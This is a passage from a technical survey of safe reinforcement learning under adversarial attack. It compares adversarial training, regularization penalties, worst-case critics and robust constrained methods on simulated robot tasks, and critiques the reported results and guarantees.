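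For a policy that draws its actions from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the method adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\tilde s\in B^\epsilon(s)}\big(\mu(\tilde s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\tilde s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

For each state in the training data, the algorithm finds the false observation that shifts the average action the most, then adjusts the policy to reduce that shift. The MAD attack maximizes the same shift. A weight sets how much the penalty on the shift counts relative to reward.

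An ordinary gradient search for the worst false observation cannot start from the true state, because the shift is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or computed an upper bound on the shift over the whole ball and minimized that bound.

In tests on simulated walking robots, the penalty raised a humanoid's reward under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6,074, and its reward without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. For a one-legged hopper, the reward under the strongest attack rose from 734 to 1,403. Adversarial training reduced the hopper's reward without an attack from 3,168 to 174 when an attacker interfered in half the training steps, and to 6 when it interfered in all of them.

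Liu and colleagues' success with adversarial training may therefore depend on details of their setup. They increased the budget gradually, and their attacker searched for observations that would lead to harmful actions in the true state. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues used for PPO searched for observations that the critic rated as bad states, but those ratings are a poor guide to what the victim will do. The two studies also used different robots and tasks.

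Zhang and colleagues measured only reward. When the penalty is used to train a constrained policy, the Lagrange multiplier still responds to cost measured without an attack, a drawback that adversarial training doesn't have. A car that drives exactly at the speed limit will exceed it if its speed reading is too low, even if it responds gently to that reading, and the penalty doesn't make it slow down.

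Liu and colleagues added the penalty to PPO-Lagrangian in three versions, which took their false observations from the MAD, maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, respectively. The MAD version kept at least 85% of the clean reward in all six tasks, but its cost under attack exceeded the limit in all six. That cost was 14 on Car-Run, 123 on Ant-Run and 126 on Car-Circle.

The maximum-cost version did very well on one task, Car-Run, where it reduced the cost under attack to 3.3 and lost less than 2% of the clean reward, much less than adversarial training did. But its cost under attack was 91 on Car-Circle, and it earned almost no reward on Ant-Circle. The maximum-reward version failed to learn a useful policy in three tasks.

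Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to the interaction between the penalty and the attack. The maximum-reward attack finds false observations for which the policy takes highly rewarding actions. The penalty then trains the policy to act on those observations as it does in the true, less rewarding state. When the robot later reaches states that really produce those observations, it has learned not to take those actions.

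### Why a later study ranked the defenses differently

Fan and colleagues used their attack built from recorded behavior to test defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives the average episode cost with a budget of 0.10.

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
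| Adversarial, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

These results reverse the ranking that Liu and colleagues found. On Car-Circle, the adversarially trained policies had costs of 65 to 67, and the policy with the maximum-cost penalty had a cost of 0.8. In the earlier tests of the same kinds of policy, the adversarially trained ones had costs of at most 9 and the penalized ones had a cost of 91.

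The perturbation budget explains part of the reversal. A budget of 0.10 is twice what the car policies trained against and four times what the drone policies trained against. If adversarial training works by teaching a margin, it should fail when the attack exceeds that margin. A car that drives 0.05 below the speed limit is safe if its reading is off by 0.05, but if the reading is off by 0.10, the car will go over the limit and stay there. So the two sets of results are compatible. Fan and colleagues also tested a budget of 0.05, which matches the car's training, but they published the defended policies' costs only for 0.10.

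A larger budget can't explain why the penalized car did so much better than before. One possibility is that Fan and colleagues' attack, which has no access to the victim's network, transferred badly to this policy. When the attack used the victim's gradients, the cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5, still far below the 101 that the same attack caused on the undefended car. They didn't report how this car did under the maximum-cost attack, which had caused a cost of 91 on such policies with half the budget.

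Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained policy per setting, while Liu and colleagues averaged over five. Training with the penalty gave erratic results. On Ant-Run, for example, the maximum-cost version's clean reward averaged 383 with a standard deviation of 257. The car with a cost of 0.8 may therefore have been an unusually robust one.

The Drone-Run results don't establish that adversarial training made the drone more vulnerable. Costs were 108 and 210 with adversarial training, compared with 66 for the undefended drone, but the attack happened to work badly on the undefended drone, causing only half as much cost as random noise.

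The cost of 0.0 on Drone-Run may be due to the drone's low speed. Fan and colleagues report that regularization lowered the clean reward on this task to 553, from 1,137 for the undefended drone. A drone that covers half the distance may stay under the speed limit even if false readings affect it strongly. Fan and colleagues excluded the drone with the maximum-reward penalty because it earned almost nothing. To compare the defenses fairly, researchers would have to match the policies' clean rewards, train several policies with each method, and attack them all at both the training budget and larger ones.

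For now, adversarial training has the stronger evidence at the budget used in training, where its advantage appeared across six tasks and five policies per task. Regularization may hold up better against larger perturbations, but the evidence for that comes from single policies. Adversarial training still helped against random noise at the larger budget. On Car-Circle, the undefended car incurred a cost of 48 under this noise, while cars trained on attacks or noise incurred costs between 0.1 and 15.

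### Slower driving and spoiled recordings

Some policies resisted the attack without any defensive training. Fan and colleagues tested FOCOPS-trained Car-Run policies, which drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian car and earned 7% to 15% less reward. At budgets up to 0.10, the attack caused no violations, even when it used the victims' gradients. At a budget of 0.20, it caused costs of 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the PPO-Lagrangian car.

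Driving slowly doesn't protect against every attack. Liu and colleagues' undefended FOCOPS cars earned about the same reward per step as these, so they were probably about as slow. Yet the maximum-cost attack, with a budget of only 0.05, raised their cost to 27.

Since this attacker learns from recordings, a robot's owner could also spoil the recordings before releasing them. Fan and colleagues tried adding noise to the observations or actions, and replacing a quarter or half of the episodes with random behavior. On Drone-Circle, this lowered the cost caused by the attack in 14 of 15 conditions. But it also made the recordings much less useful to honest users, because a policy trained to imitate them earned at most 387, compared with 740 from clean recordings. On Car-Circle, the cost changed little, rising in some conditions and falling in others. On Drone-Run, the attack caused 2.4 to 25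 times as much cost with spoiled recordings at budgets up to 0.10, perhaps because the clean recordings had given the attacker such a poor stand-in for the victim.

Keeping a defended policy's recordings private doesn't help much either. When the attack used recordings of undefended policies instead, it still caused defended policies to incur more cost than random noise did in 40 of 54 conditions.

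### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

The greedy attacker's weakness is its critic, which ignores later attacks. A worst-case critic includes them. According to Nakanishi and colleagues' 2024 paper, a method called WocaR had used such a critic for reward in 2022. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, proposed one for cost. It should satisfy

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q_c(s',a')\Big],$$

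where $\Omega(s')$ is the set of actions that the attacker could cause in the next state by altering the observation within its budget. Suppose the car would normally set its throttle to 0.5, with a predicted future cost of 5, and a false reading could move the throttle anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the predicted cost is highest at 0.6, where it is 10, the worst-case critic uses 10 and an ordinary critic uses 5. Because the same critic appears on both sides of the equation, it assumes that the attacks will continue at every later step.

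Training this critic doesn't require running an attack. The algorithm works through the policy network layer by layer to calculate lower and upper bounds on each component of the action over the whole ball of possible observations. These bounds may include actions that no permitted observation would cause, so the estimated worst-case cost should, if anything, be too high. TCRL then applies the cost limit to this estimate instead of the ordinary expected cost.

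The published definition takes the maximum over $\Omega(s')$, but the critic's training loss and the convergence proof take the minimum, which is the best case for a cost. The minimum may be a mistake left over from the version for reward, where it is the worst case. If the code also took the minimum, the critic learned the lowest cost that a perturbation could lead to, and something other than a worst-case critic must explain the results.

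TCRL also limits how strongly successive rewards correlate and how quickly their distribution changes. Xu and colleagues intend these limits to stop an attacker from predicting the reward from its recent values, but an attacker that already has the victim's critics wouldn't need to make that prediction. When Xu and colleagues removed the limits, the reward under attack fell by 51 to 155, but the cost barely rose in two tasks and dropped to zero in the other two. Removing the worst-case critic raised the cost in all four tasks, by 2.4 to 26.

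### A temporally coupled attack

Xu and colleagues designed TCRL for attacks whose perturbations build up over time, such as a beam of light that gradually blinds a car's camera. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, their attacker must obey

$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a constant between 0 and 1. This is an additional restriction on top of the usual budget $\epsilon$, so a perfect coupled attacker could never do more damage than a perfect ordinary one. The restriction also wears off. An attacker that uses its full budget gains $\alpha\epsilon$ of freedom at each step. With $\alpha=0.1$, it can make any change that the budget permits after at most 20 steps.

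The attack mainly targets reward. It minimizes $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ over actions with $\lambda$ below 1, so a unit of lost reward counts for more than a unit of added cost. The table compares it with the maximum-cost attack, again with a cost limit of 5.

| Task | Coupled attack, undefended | Coupled attack, ADV-PPOL | Coupled attack, TCRL | Maximum cost, ADV-PPOL | Maximum cost, TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
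| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The introduction to *TCRL* reports a cost reduction of up to 190.77 times. The figure comes from Car-Run, where policies trained on random noise had a cost of 34.52 under the coupled attack and TCRL had 0.18. The ratio is huge because 0.18 is so close to zero. ADV-PPOL had a cost of 0.36 in the same test, and its difference from TCRL has no practical importance because both costs are far below the limit of 5.

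TCRL's main advantage over ADV-PPOL was on the two ball tasks, where it kept the cost within the limit under the coupled attack and ADV-PPOL did not. Under the maximum-cost attack, ADV-PPOL had the lower cost in all four tasks, and TCRL exceeded the limit in three. Xu and colleagues point out that ADV-PPOL had trained on that attack. But a correct worst-case critic would cover every attack within the budget, including this one, so TCRL either misjudged the worst-case cost or didn't keep it under the limit.

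TCRL lost less clean reward overall, 7% to 17% compared with 6% to 31% for ADV-PPOL, and the difference was largest on Ball-Circle. The Car-Circle results deserve less weight because even the undefended car earned only 175 there, compared with 447 in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### Faster training and attackers that hold back

Other recent work has made robust training more efficient and less damaging to ordinary performance, but mostly for policies without a cost limit. The usual approach alternates between training the victim against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed victim, which takes about twice as many simulator steps as ordinary training. It also rules out off-policy algorithms, which save steps by reusing old experience, because the attacker can't learn from records of a victim that has since changed.

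Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, removed the attacker's separate training. Whatever the attacker gains, the victim loses, so a single critic can serve both. The attacker chooses a false observation with probability

$$\nu(\tilde s|s)\propto p(\tilde s|s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\tilde s)/\tau\big),$$

where $p$ is uniform over the permitted ball, $V(s,\tilde s)$ is the victim's expected future reward if it sees $\tilde s$ in state $s$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the attacker prefers the worst observations. With $\tau=1$, an observation that leads to a reward of 8 is about 7.4 times as likely as one that leads to 10. A second version mixes the single worst observation with uniform noise.

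On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a policy trained with an ordinary off-policy method earned a reward of 10,985 without an attack and −51 under the strongest attack. A policy trained with the second version for a million simulator steps earned 6,027 without an attack and 4,647 under the strongest one. An older method, which alternated between training the policy and training the attacker, needed ten million steps and earned 3,504 under the strongest attack.

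The protection reduced the clean reward by 45% on HalfCheetah but by much less on other robots. On a two-legged walker, the first version lost 4% of the clean reward and raised the worst-case reward from 337 to 4,981. Zhang and colleagues' penalty alone did slightly better there, with a worst-case reward of 5,180 and almost no loss of clean reward.

Nakanishi and colleagues did not measure safety cost, and extending their method to a constrained policy would require separate worst-case critics for reward and cost. A single critic is enough when the policy and the adversary compete over one quantity, but the false observation that lowers a constrained policy's reward the most is often not the one that raises its cost the most.

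*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) instead adjusts the attack's strength to the situation. A robot in an open area can recover from badly distorted readings, but the same distortion on a narrow bridge may make crossing impossible, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. ADV-PPOL's growing budget doesn't address this problem because, at any moment, it is the same in every situation.

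Schott and colleagues limit the attack's strength so that, in every situation, the best possible policy for coping with the attack can still earn the worst-case reward plus a fixed share of the difference between that and the unattacked reward. If the best reward is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, a share of 0.3 means that at least $20+0.3\times80=44$ must be achievable. They train a critic to estimate the achievable reward at each attack strength and use its estimates to set the strength. They report that intermediate shares gave better robustness than a fixed or randomly chosen strength and preserved ordinary performance.

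Regularization has also improved. Yamabe and colleagues' penalty, which fades over the episode, preserved more clean reward than a constant one, but they didn't test its effect on safety cost either. Schott and colleagues' rule is also based only on reward, so it could allow an attack so strong that a policy can earn the remaining reward only by breaking the cost limit. When training a constrained policy, the trainer would also have to check that some policy can still earn that reward within the limit.

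## Keeping a constraint against an adversary that acts in the environment

Training a policy to withstand an adversary that acts in the environment, such as one that pushes a robot or blocks a car, is harder when the policy must also stay within a safety limit. The adversary can lower the policy's reward or make it break the limit, and the behavior that does the most damage to one may barely affect the other. Researchers have found several ways to handle this conflict, but most of the guarantees are loose, one turned out to be wrong, and nearly all the tests involve small simulated tasks.

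### Two worst cases in one problem

Researchers began training policies against physical disturbances before they added a safety limit. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two neural networks together, a protagonist that controlled the robot and an adversary that disturbed it. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied the idea to driving and noted that a trained adversary may not resemble the disturbances a real car meets.

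With a safety limit, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\bar\pi}\ J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\bar\pi}\ J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\ge b.$$

This is the version in Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*. Here $\bar\pi$ is the adversary's policy, $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_u$ is the expected total of a safety score, and $b$ is the lowest $J_u$ allowed. If the safety score is minus the cost, $b$ is minus the cost threshold. The two minimums are taken separately, so the limit must hold against the adversary that is worst for safety, even if that adversary hardly affects reward.

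In a closely related problem, the robust CMDP, the designer doesn't know exactly how the environment responds to actions, so the policy has to stay within its limit even in the worst of a set of possible environments. Ganguly and colleagues argue that such a set can't represent an opponent who reacts to the agent's policy, such as a driver who speeds up to stop a car from merging.

The problem above is itself a robust CMDP, as long as the reward may also differ between environments. Each fixed adversary policy defines one environment in the set, and the worst environment depends on the agent's policy, just as the worst adversary does. Most work on robust CMDPs uses other sets, such as all environments close to a nominal model, but the general difficulties are the same.

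### An unsafe policy that looks safe

A natural way to extend Lagrangian training is to train a single adversary to minimize the weighted sum the agent maximizes, $J_r+\lambda J_u$. Xu and colleagues' temporally coupled attack minimized a sum of this kind.

Suppose the limit is $b=0.5$ and a policy could face either of two adversaries. Adversary $x$ blocks the robot's way, which ruins its reward but keeps it safe. Adversary $y$ lets the robot work but pushes it toward danger. The table lists each adversary objective and its value at two settings of $\lambda$. At each setting, the adversary picks the row with the lower value.

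| | Reward | Safety | Weighted sum, $\lambda=0.5$ | Weighted sum, $\lambda=2$ | Penalty on violations, $\lambda=2$ | Penalty on violations, $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $y$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The policy is unsafe, because $y$ can bring its safety down to 0.3. But an adversary that minimizes the weighted sum chooses $x$ whenever

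$$0.2+0.9\lambda<0.8+0.3\lambda,$$

which means whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. Training then records a safety of 0.9, well above the limit, so the multiplier shrinks and $y$ never appears. If $\lambda$ starts above 1, the adversary chooses $y$, training records the violation, and the multiplier grows. Whether training notices the danger therefore depends on where the multiplier starts.

A large fixed $\lambda$ would expose $y$, but it would also reward the agent for more safety than the limit requires. With $\lambda=2$, a policy with a worst-case reward of 0.3 and safety of 0.9 scores 2.1. A policy with a reward of 0.7 and safety of 0.5 scores 1.7, even though it also meets the limit and earns more than twice the reward.

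### Charging only for violations

Ganguly and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a penalty that applies only below the limit:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}\Big[J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\,[\,b-J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\,]_+\Big],\qquad [z]_+=\max(z,0).$$

In the example, $x$ causes no violation, so its value stays at 0.2. The value for $y$ is $0.8-0.2\lambda$, which falls below 0.2 once $\lambda$ exceeds 3. The adversary then chooses $y$, and the violation appears in training. A feasible policy incurs no penalty under any adversary, however large $\lambda$ is, so its score is its worst-case reward.

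Smaller violations require a larger $\lambda$. If $y$ brought safety down to 0.49 instead of 0.3, its value would be $0.8-0.01\lambda$, and the adversary would choose it only if $\lambda$ were above 60. Any fixed $\lambda$ can therefore allow small violations. If total reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and some feasible policy exists, the best policy for the penalized problem can fall short of the limit by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. A larger shortfall would bring a penalty greater than any reward the policy could earn, so the feasible policy would score higher.

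### A gap that remains with two adversaries

A designer could also keep the multiplier and train a separate adversary for each quantity. In the example, the Lagrangian would then be $0.2+\lambda(0.3-0.5)$, which shows the violation at every positive $\lambda$. But this method can still give the wrong answer, because the problem may lack strong duality. Strong duality means that the best Lagrangian and constrained values are equal, and ordinary CMDPs have it under mild conditions.

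*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states, which could represent a machine that is either working or cooling. The machine earns 1 reward for each step of work and 1 safety point for each step of cooling. While working, it can request a cooling step, but the request succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. After one step of cooling, it returns to work.

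The worst case for reward is a success rate of 75%, because the machine then works least. The worst case for safety is 25%, because it then cools least. With a discount factor of 0.5, three policies have the following worst-case totals:

| Policy | Reward | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Never request cooling | 2.000 | 0 |
| Request it in 47% of working steps | 1.700 | 0.111 |
| Always request cooling | 1.455 | 0.222 |

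If the safety limit is 1/9, the best policy is the middle one, with a reward of 1.700. The best value of the Lagrangian problem is 1.727, the average of the rewards in the top and bottom rows. Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a limit of 1, which no policy can meet in this example because the highest worst-case safety is 2/9. Their formulas still give a gap for limits that the machine can meet.

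The gap closes if the machine is allowed to flip a coin before each episode and then either always or never request cooling. Its worst-case totals are then 1.727 for reward and 0.111 for safety, so it meets the limit and its reward equals the Lagrangian value. The boundary lemma for ordinary CMDPs used the same kind of randomization. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) also recovers strong duality by using a different class of policies. But the coin-flipping machine doesn't cool at all in half of its episodes, which a designer might not accept.

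The trouble comes from combining the constraint with the uncertainty. For problems without a constraint, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves another kind of duality, in which the best guaranteed reward is the same whether the agent commits to its policy before or after the worst environment is known.

### Methods for robust constrained problems

Even when strong duality holds, a Lagrangian method must still find the best policy for a given multiplier. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) showed in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that gradient training can get stuck before finding it. In their example, with just two possible environments, a change that improves the objective in one worsens the constraint in the other. Training stops at a bad policy because the two gradients cancel there. The resulting loss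 can be at least $3\gamma/16$ of the largest possible total cost, which is about 17% for a discount factor of 0.9.

They proposed to avoid adding the gradients. Put in terms of reward, their method sets a target $y$ and searches for

$$\max_\pi\ \min\big\{\,J_r^{\text{worst}}(\pi)-y,\ \ J_u^{\text{worst}}(\pi)-b\,\big\}.$$

If the result is at least zero, some policy earns the target $y$ and respects the limit, so the method raises the target. Otherwise it lowers the target. In this approach, called the epigraph form, each training step improves only the smaller of the two margins. In tests on randomly generated environments with five constraints, the method found feasible policies in all three settings, while the Lagrangian versions failed to do so in some of them.

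Kitamura and colleagues also published a proof that the method always finds a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum now states that this main result is incorrect. Taking the worst of several quantities can itself cause gradient training to get stuck at a suboptimal policy. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible environments, in which training gets stuck at a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy has a cost of 0.1.

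The 2026 paper also proves that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even if the environment can vary independently for each state and action. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. With several safety limits, even deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard. With only one, this is easier to decide, because standard methods for robust MDPs can find the policy with the best worst-case safety. These hardness results concern the most difficult cases, so the epigraph method may still work well on many real problems.

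Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, uses no multiplier either. In each round, it checks the policy's worst-case scores. If the policy violates a safety limit, the algorithm improves safety. If the reward is below the best that a feasible policy has achieved so far, it improves reward. If the policy passes both checks, the algorithm saves it and updates the reward target. In the published pseudocode, the new target equals the current reward and the policy doesn't change, so the algorithm would stay at the first policy that passed. Presumably the target has to be somewhat higher than the current reward.

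The guarantee for this algorithm allows an error that more training can't remove. Both the lost reward and the permitted violation include a term proportional to $c$, the largest total variation distance between the transition probabilities of any two possible environments. An earlier version of the proof left out this term, a mistake found during public discussion of the paper. The guarantee is useful if the environments are nearly identical, but a strong adversary makes $c$ large, which increases the permitted violation.

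In a test on a four-by-six grid, the algorithm learned a longer path that stayed safe when the agent sometimes slipped. The version that ignored uncertainty learned the shortest path, which risked breaking the limit.

### Learning the environment and the adversary together

RHC-UCRL, an algorithm by Ganguly and colleagues, uses experience to learn a model of how the environment responds to the two players, and it tracks how uncertain each of the model's predictions is. For example, the model might predict that a pole's next angle will be 0.10, give or take 0.02.

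From this model, the algorithm makes two estimates of reward and safety. The optimistic estimate assumes that every uncertain outcome goes the agent's way, within the margin of error, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the opposite. In the example, if a smaller angle is better, they use 0.08 and 0.12. Each training episode then has four steps:

1. The algorithm chooses the agent's policy that has the best worst-case penalized score under the optimistic estimate.
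2. It chooses the adversary that does the most damage to this policy under the pessimistic estimate.
3. The two policies play an episode against each other.
4. The algorithm updates the model with the new data.

The agent uses optimistic estimates to choose policies that might be good, and if they turn out to be bad, the new data corrects the model. The adversary uses pessimistic estimates to find places where the agent might fail. As the model improves, the two estimates move closer together.

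The designer has to control both players during training, which is possible in a simulator but not on a public road. The method also assumes that the reward and safety functions are known, that the environment responds smoothly to actions, and that the model's margins of error are reliable.

### What the guarantee covers

Ganguly and colleagues prove that the algorithm's total regret and total violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes $T$, so the average of each per episode approaches zero. Regret is the difference between the best safe policy's worst-case reward and that of the policy used. Violations still happen during training. Total violation counts only shortfalls below the limit, so a very safe episode can't make up for an unsafe one.

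Both bounds contain the factor

$$\beta_T^H C^H,\qquad C=(1+L_f+2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2+L_{\bar\pi}^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\beta_T$ sets the width of the model's margin of error, and the $L$ terms measure how sharply the environment, the model's uncertainty and the two policies respond to changes. Small prediction errors can multiply at every step, so the factor grows exponentially with the episode's length. Even if $C$ were only 1.1, $C^H$ would be about 190 million for a 200-step episode. The theorem shows that the averages eventually approach zero, but it gives no useful figure for a realistic amount of training.

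The choice of $\lambda$ slows progress further. The proof sets $\lambda=T^k$ with $k$ between 0 and 1/2. A larger penalty reduces the violations that go unpunished, which add up to about $T^{1-k}$, but it raises the regret bound to about $T^{1/2+k}$. The published violation bound includes the $T^{1-k}$ term in a factor $\alpha$, which grows with $T$. The best balance is $k=1/4$, where both totals grow roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Reducing the average violation tenfold would then take 10,000 times as many episodes.

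The violation total also uses a weaker measure than the original problem does. It is

$$V_T=\sum_{t=1}^T[\,b-J_u(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)\,]_+,$$

where $\bar\pi_t$ is the adversary that actually played in episode $t$. The constraint requires safety against the worst adversary. In the earlier example, with $\lambda=2$ and an accurate model, the algorithm would choose $x$ to play and record no violation, although $y$ could still cause one.

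The same proof technique can close most of this hole. The algorithm chose $\bar\pi_t$ because it had the lowest penalized score, so any other adversary's penalty can be larger by at most the difference in reward, which is at most $R_{\max}$. The worst-case violation is therefore at most

$$[\,b-J_u(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)\,]_+ + \frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda} + \text{model error along the path played}.$$

With $\lambda=T^k$, the average of this quantity also approaches zero, so the weaker measure is more a limitation of the theorem as stated than of the algorithm. But both arguments assume that the algorithm finds the exact best policy and adversary in every episode. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that these searches are hard, and their experiments use neural networks to find approximate answers.

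### Tests on a cart and a pendulum

The experiments use two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the adversary disturbs the speeds of the cart and the pole. The cost is the cart's distance from the center, summed over the episode, with a limit of 30. In Pendulum, the agent applies torque to keep a pendulum upright, and the adversary disturbs its angle and speed. The cost is 1 for each step the pendulum spends below a height of 0.7.

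Ganguly and colleagues compared RHC-UCRL only with RH-UCRL, an earlier algorithm that trains against an adversary but has no safety limit. On CartPole, RHC-UCRL reached a reward near the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost under 30. RH-UCRL exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes and never returned below it. On Pendulum, RH-UCRL received more reward but remained in the unsafe range, while RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit.

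An algorithm that ignores cost is likely to break a cost limit, so the comparison mainly shows that the penalty has an effect. It doesn't show whether the penalty works better than a Lagrange multiplier, or whether training against an adversary makes a constrained policy safer than ordinary constrained training would. On CartPole, RHC-UCRL earned slightly more reward than the unconstrained algorithm, which wouldn't happen if the unconstrained policy were perfectly trained.

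The experiments used a fixed $\lambda$ of 30 for CartPole. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, $R_{\max}/\lambda$ is about 17, so under the theory the cost could exceed the limit by more than 50%. The measured cost stayed below the limit against the adversary used in the experiment, but the researchers report no test against a new adversary trained against the finished policy.

### States that stay safe under any disturbance

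A limit on total cost lets a policy be unsafe some of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the system to be safe at every step, whatever the adversary does. Being safe now isn't enough to guarantee this, since a car one meter from a wall may already be going too fast to stop.

The states from which some policy can stay safe forever, under any permitted disturbance, make up the maximal robust invariant set. Let $h(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative when state $s$ is unsafe. The best margin that the agent can guarantee from $s$ is

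$$V_h^*(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a}\min_{\bar a}V_h^*(s')\Big\},$$

where $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar a$ is the disturbance and $s'$ is the next state. This margin is the smaller of the present one and the best one the agent can guarantee from the next step on. The set contains every state with $V_h^*(s)\ge 0$.

A companion paper by the same group, *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), tests this on a simple moving object. Its position must stay between −2 and 2, and its speed must not exceed 2. The agent can accelerate or brake by up to 1, and the adversary can push by up to 0.5. At speed 1, the object needs a distance of 0.5 to stop if nothing disturbs it. If the adversary pushes with full force in the direction of motion, the net braking falls to 0.5 and the stopping distance doubles to 1.

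A calculation over every position and speed shows that the agent can stay safe forever from about 83% of the permitted states without disturbances, and from about 67% with them. Li and colleagues used neural networks to learn these sets of safe states, and the results closely matched the exact sets. If the adversary could push as hard as the agent can brake, no training method could produce an agent that is guaranteed to stop the object.

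### Separate adversaries for safety and reward

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* uses the invariant set to separate the worst case for safety from the worst case for reward. It trains a safety policy against an adversary that tries to cause violations, which identifies the actions that keep the system inside the set. A task policy then chooses only among those actions and trains against a second adversary that tries to lower reward. Outside the set, where the first adversary can force a violation, the task policy copies the safety policy.

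In the two-adversary example, adversary $y$ would rule out unsafe actions before reward was considered, so $x$ couldn't hide the danger. Inside the set, the remaining problem has no constraint, and Li and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to the best policy in deterministic environments with finitely many states. The proof doesn't apply directly to DRAC, the practical version, because it uses neural networks and enforces the safety condition with a learned multiplier for each state.

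DRAC was tested on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five training runs each. The adversary applied forces to the cart and the walker's body, and disturbed the car's controls. Only DRAC and a simpler version without the reward adversary stayed safe in all conditions, and DRAC earned considerably more reward of the two.

SAC-Lagrangian, one of the other methods, trains with a cost limit but no adversary. It stayed safe without disturbances but violated its constraints under the trained adversaries. The companion paper reports the same result on a cart and a simulated quadrotor. This is some of the most direct evidence that a constraint learned under ordinary conditions can fail against an adversary that acts in the environment, although the adversary was a disturbing force rather than another robot or vehicle.

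The experiments include no random disturbances of the same strength as the adversary's, so they don't show how much of the harm came from the adversary's training. The adversaries had also trained against DRAC, and one trained specifically against SAC-Lagrangian might have done even more damage to SAC-Lagrangian. DRAC, in turn, faced opponents it had already practiced against. The defended Go programs learned to beat their old attackers but lost to new ones, and testing whether DRAC has the same weakness would require freezing its policy and training a new safety adversary against it.

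Li and colleagues also report considerable constraint violations during training and recommend training only in a simulator. A policy trained this way is safe in the real world only if the simulator's disturbances are at least as strong as the real ones.

### Which method came first

The two papers from 2023 both train a constrained policy against an adversary that acts in the environment, and one of them poses the problem as a constrained game with separate adversaries for safety and reward. They contradict the claim by Ganguly and colleagues, who cite neither paper, that their work is, to the best of their knowledge, the first to study safety-constrained reinforcement learning under explicit adversarial dynamics.

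Their narrower claim to have the first guarantees of sublinear regret and violation in this setting is consistent with the earlier work. Li and colleagues prove that their procedure eventually finds the best policy when the environment is known, but they do not establish how many violations occur while an agent learns an unknown one.

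## Proven bounds, safety filters and attack detection

A policy that withstands every attack researchers have tried may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proven limit on the damage that any attack within a stated budget can do, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It holds only under its assumptions, so a certificate for altered observations doesn't cover alterations beyond its budget or another car that blocks the road. The cost bounds that Liu and colleagues derived from a policy's sensitivity are also certificates, but for most useful policies they exceed the largest possible cost. Other methods give more useful bounds for short episodes. Engineers can also add a filter that corrects unsafe actions as the machine runs, or a detector that raises an alarm during an attack.

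### Hiding the attack in noise

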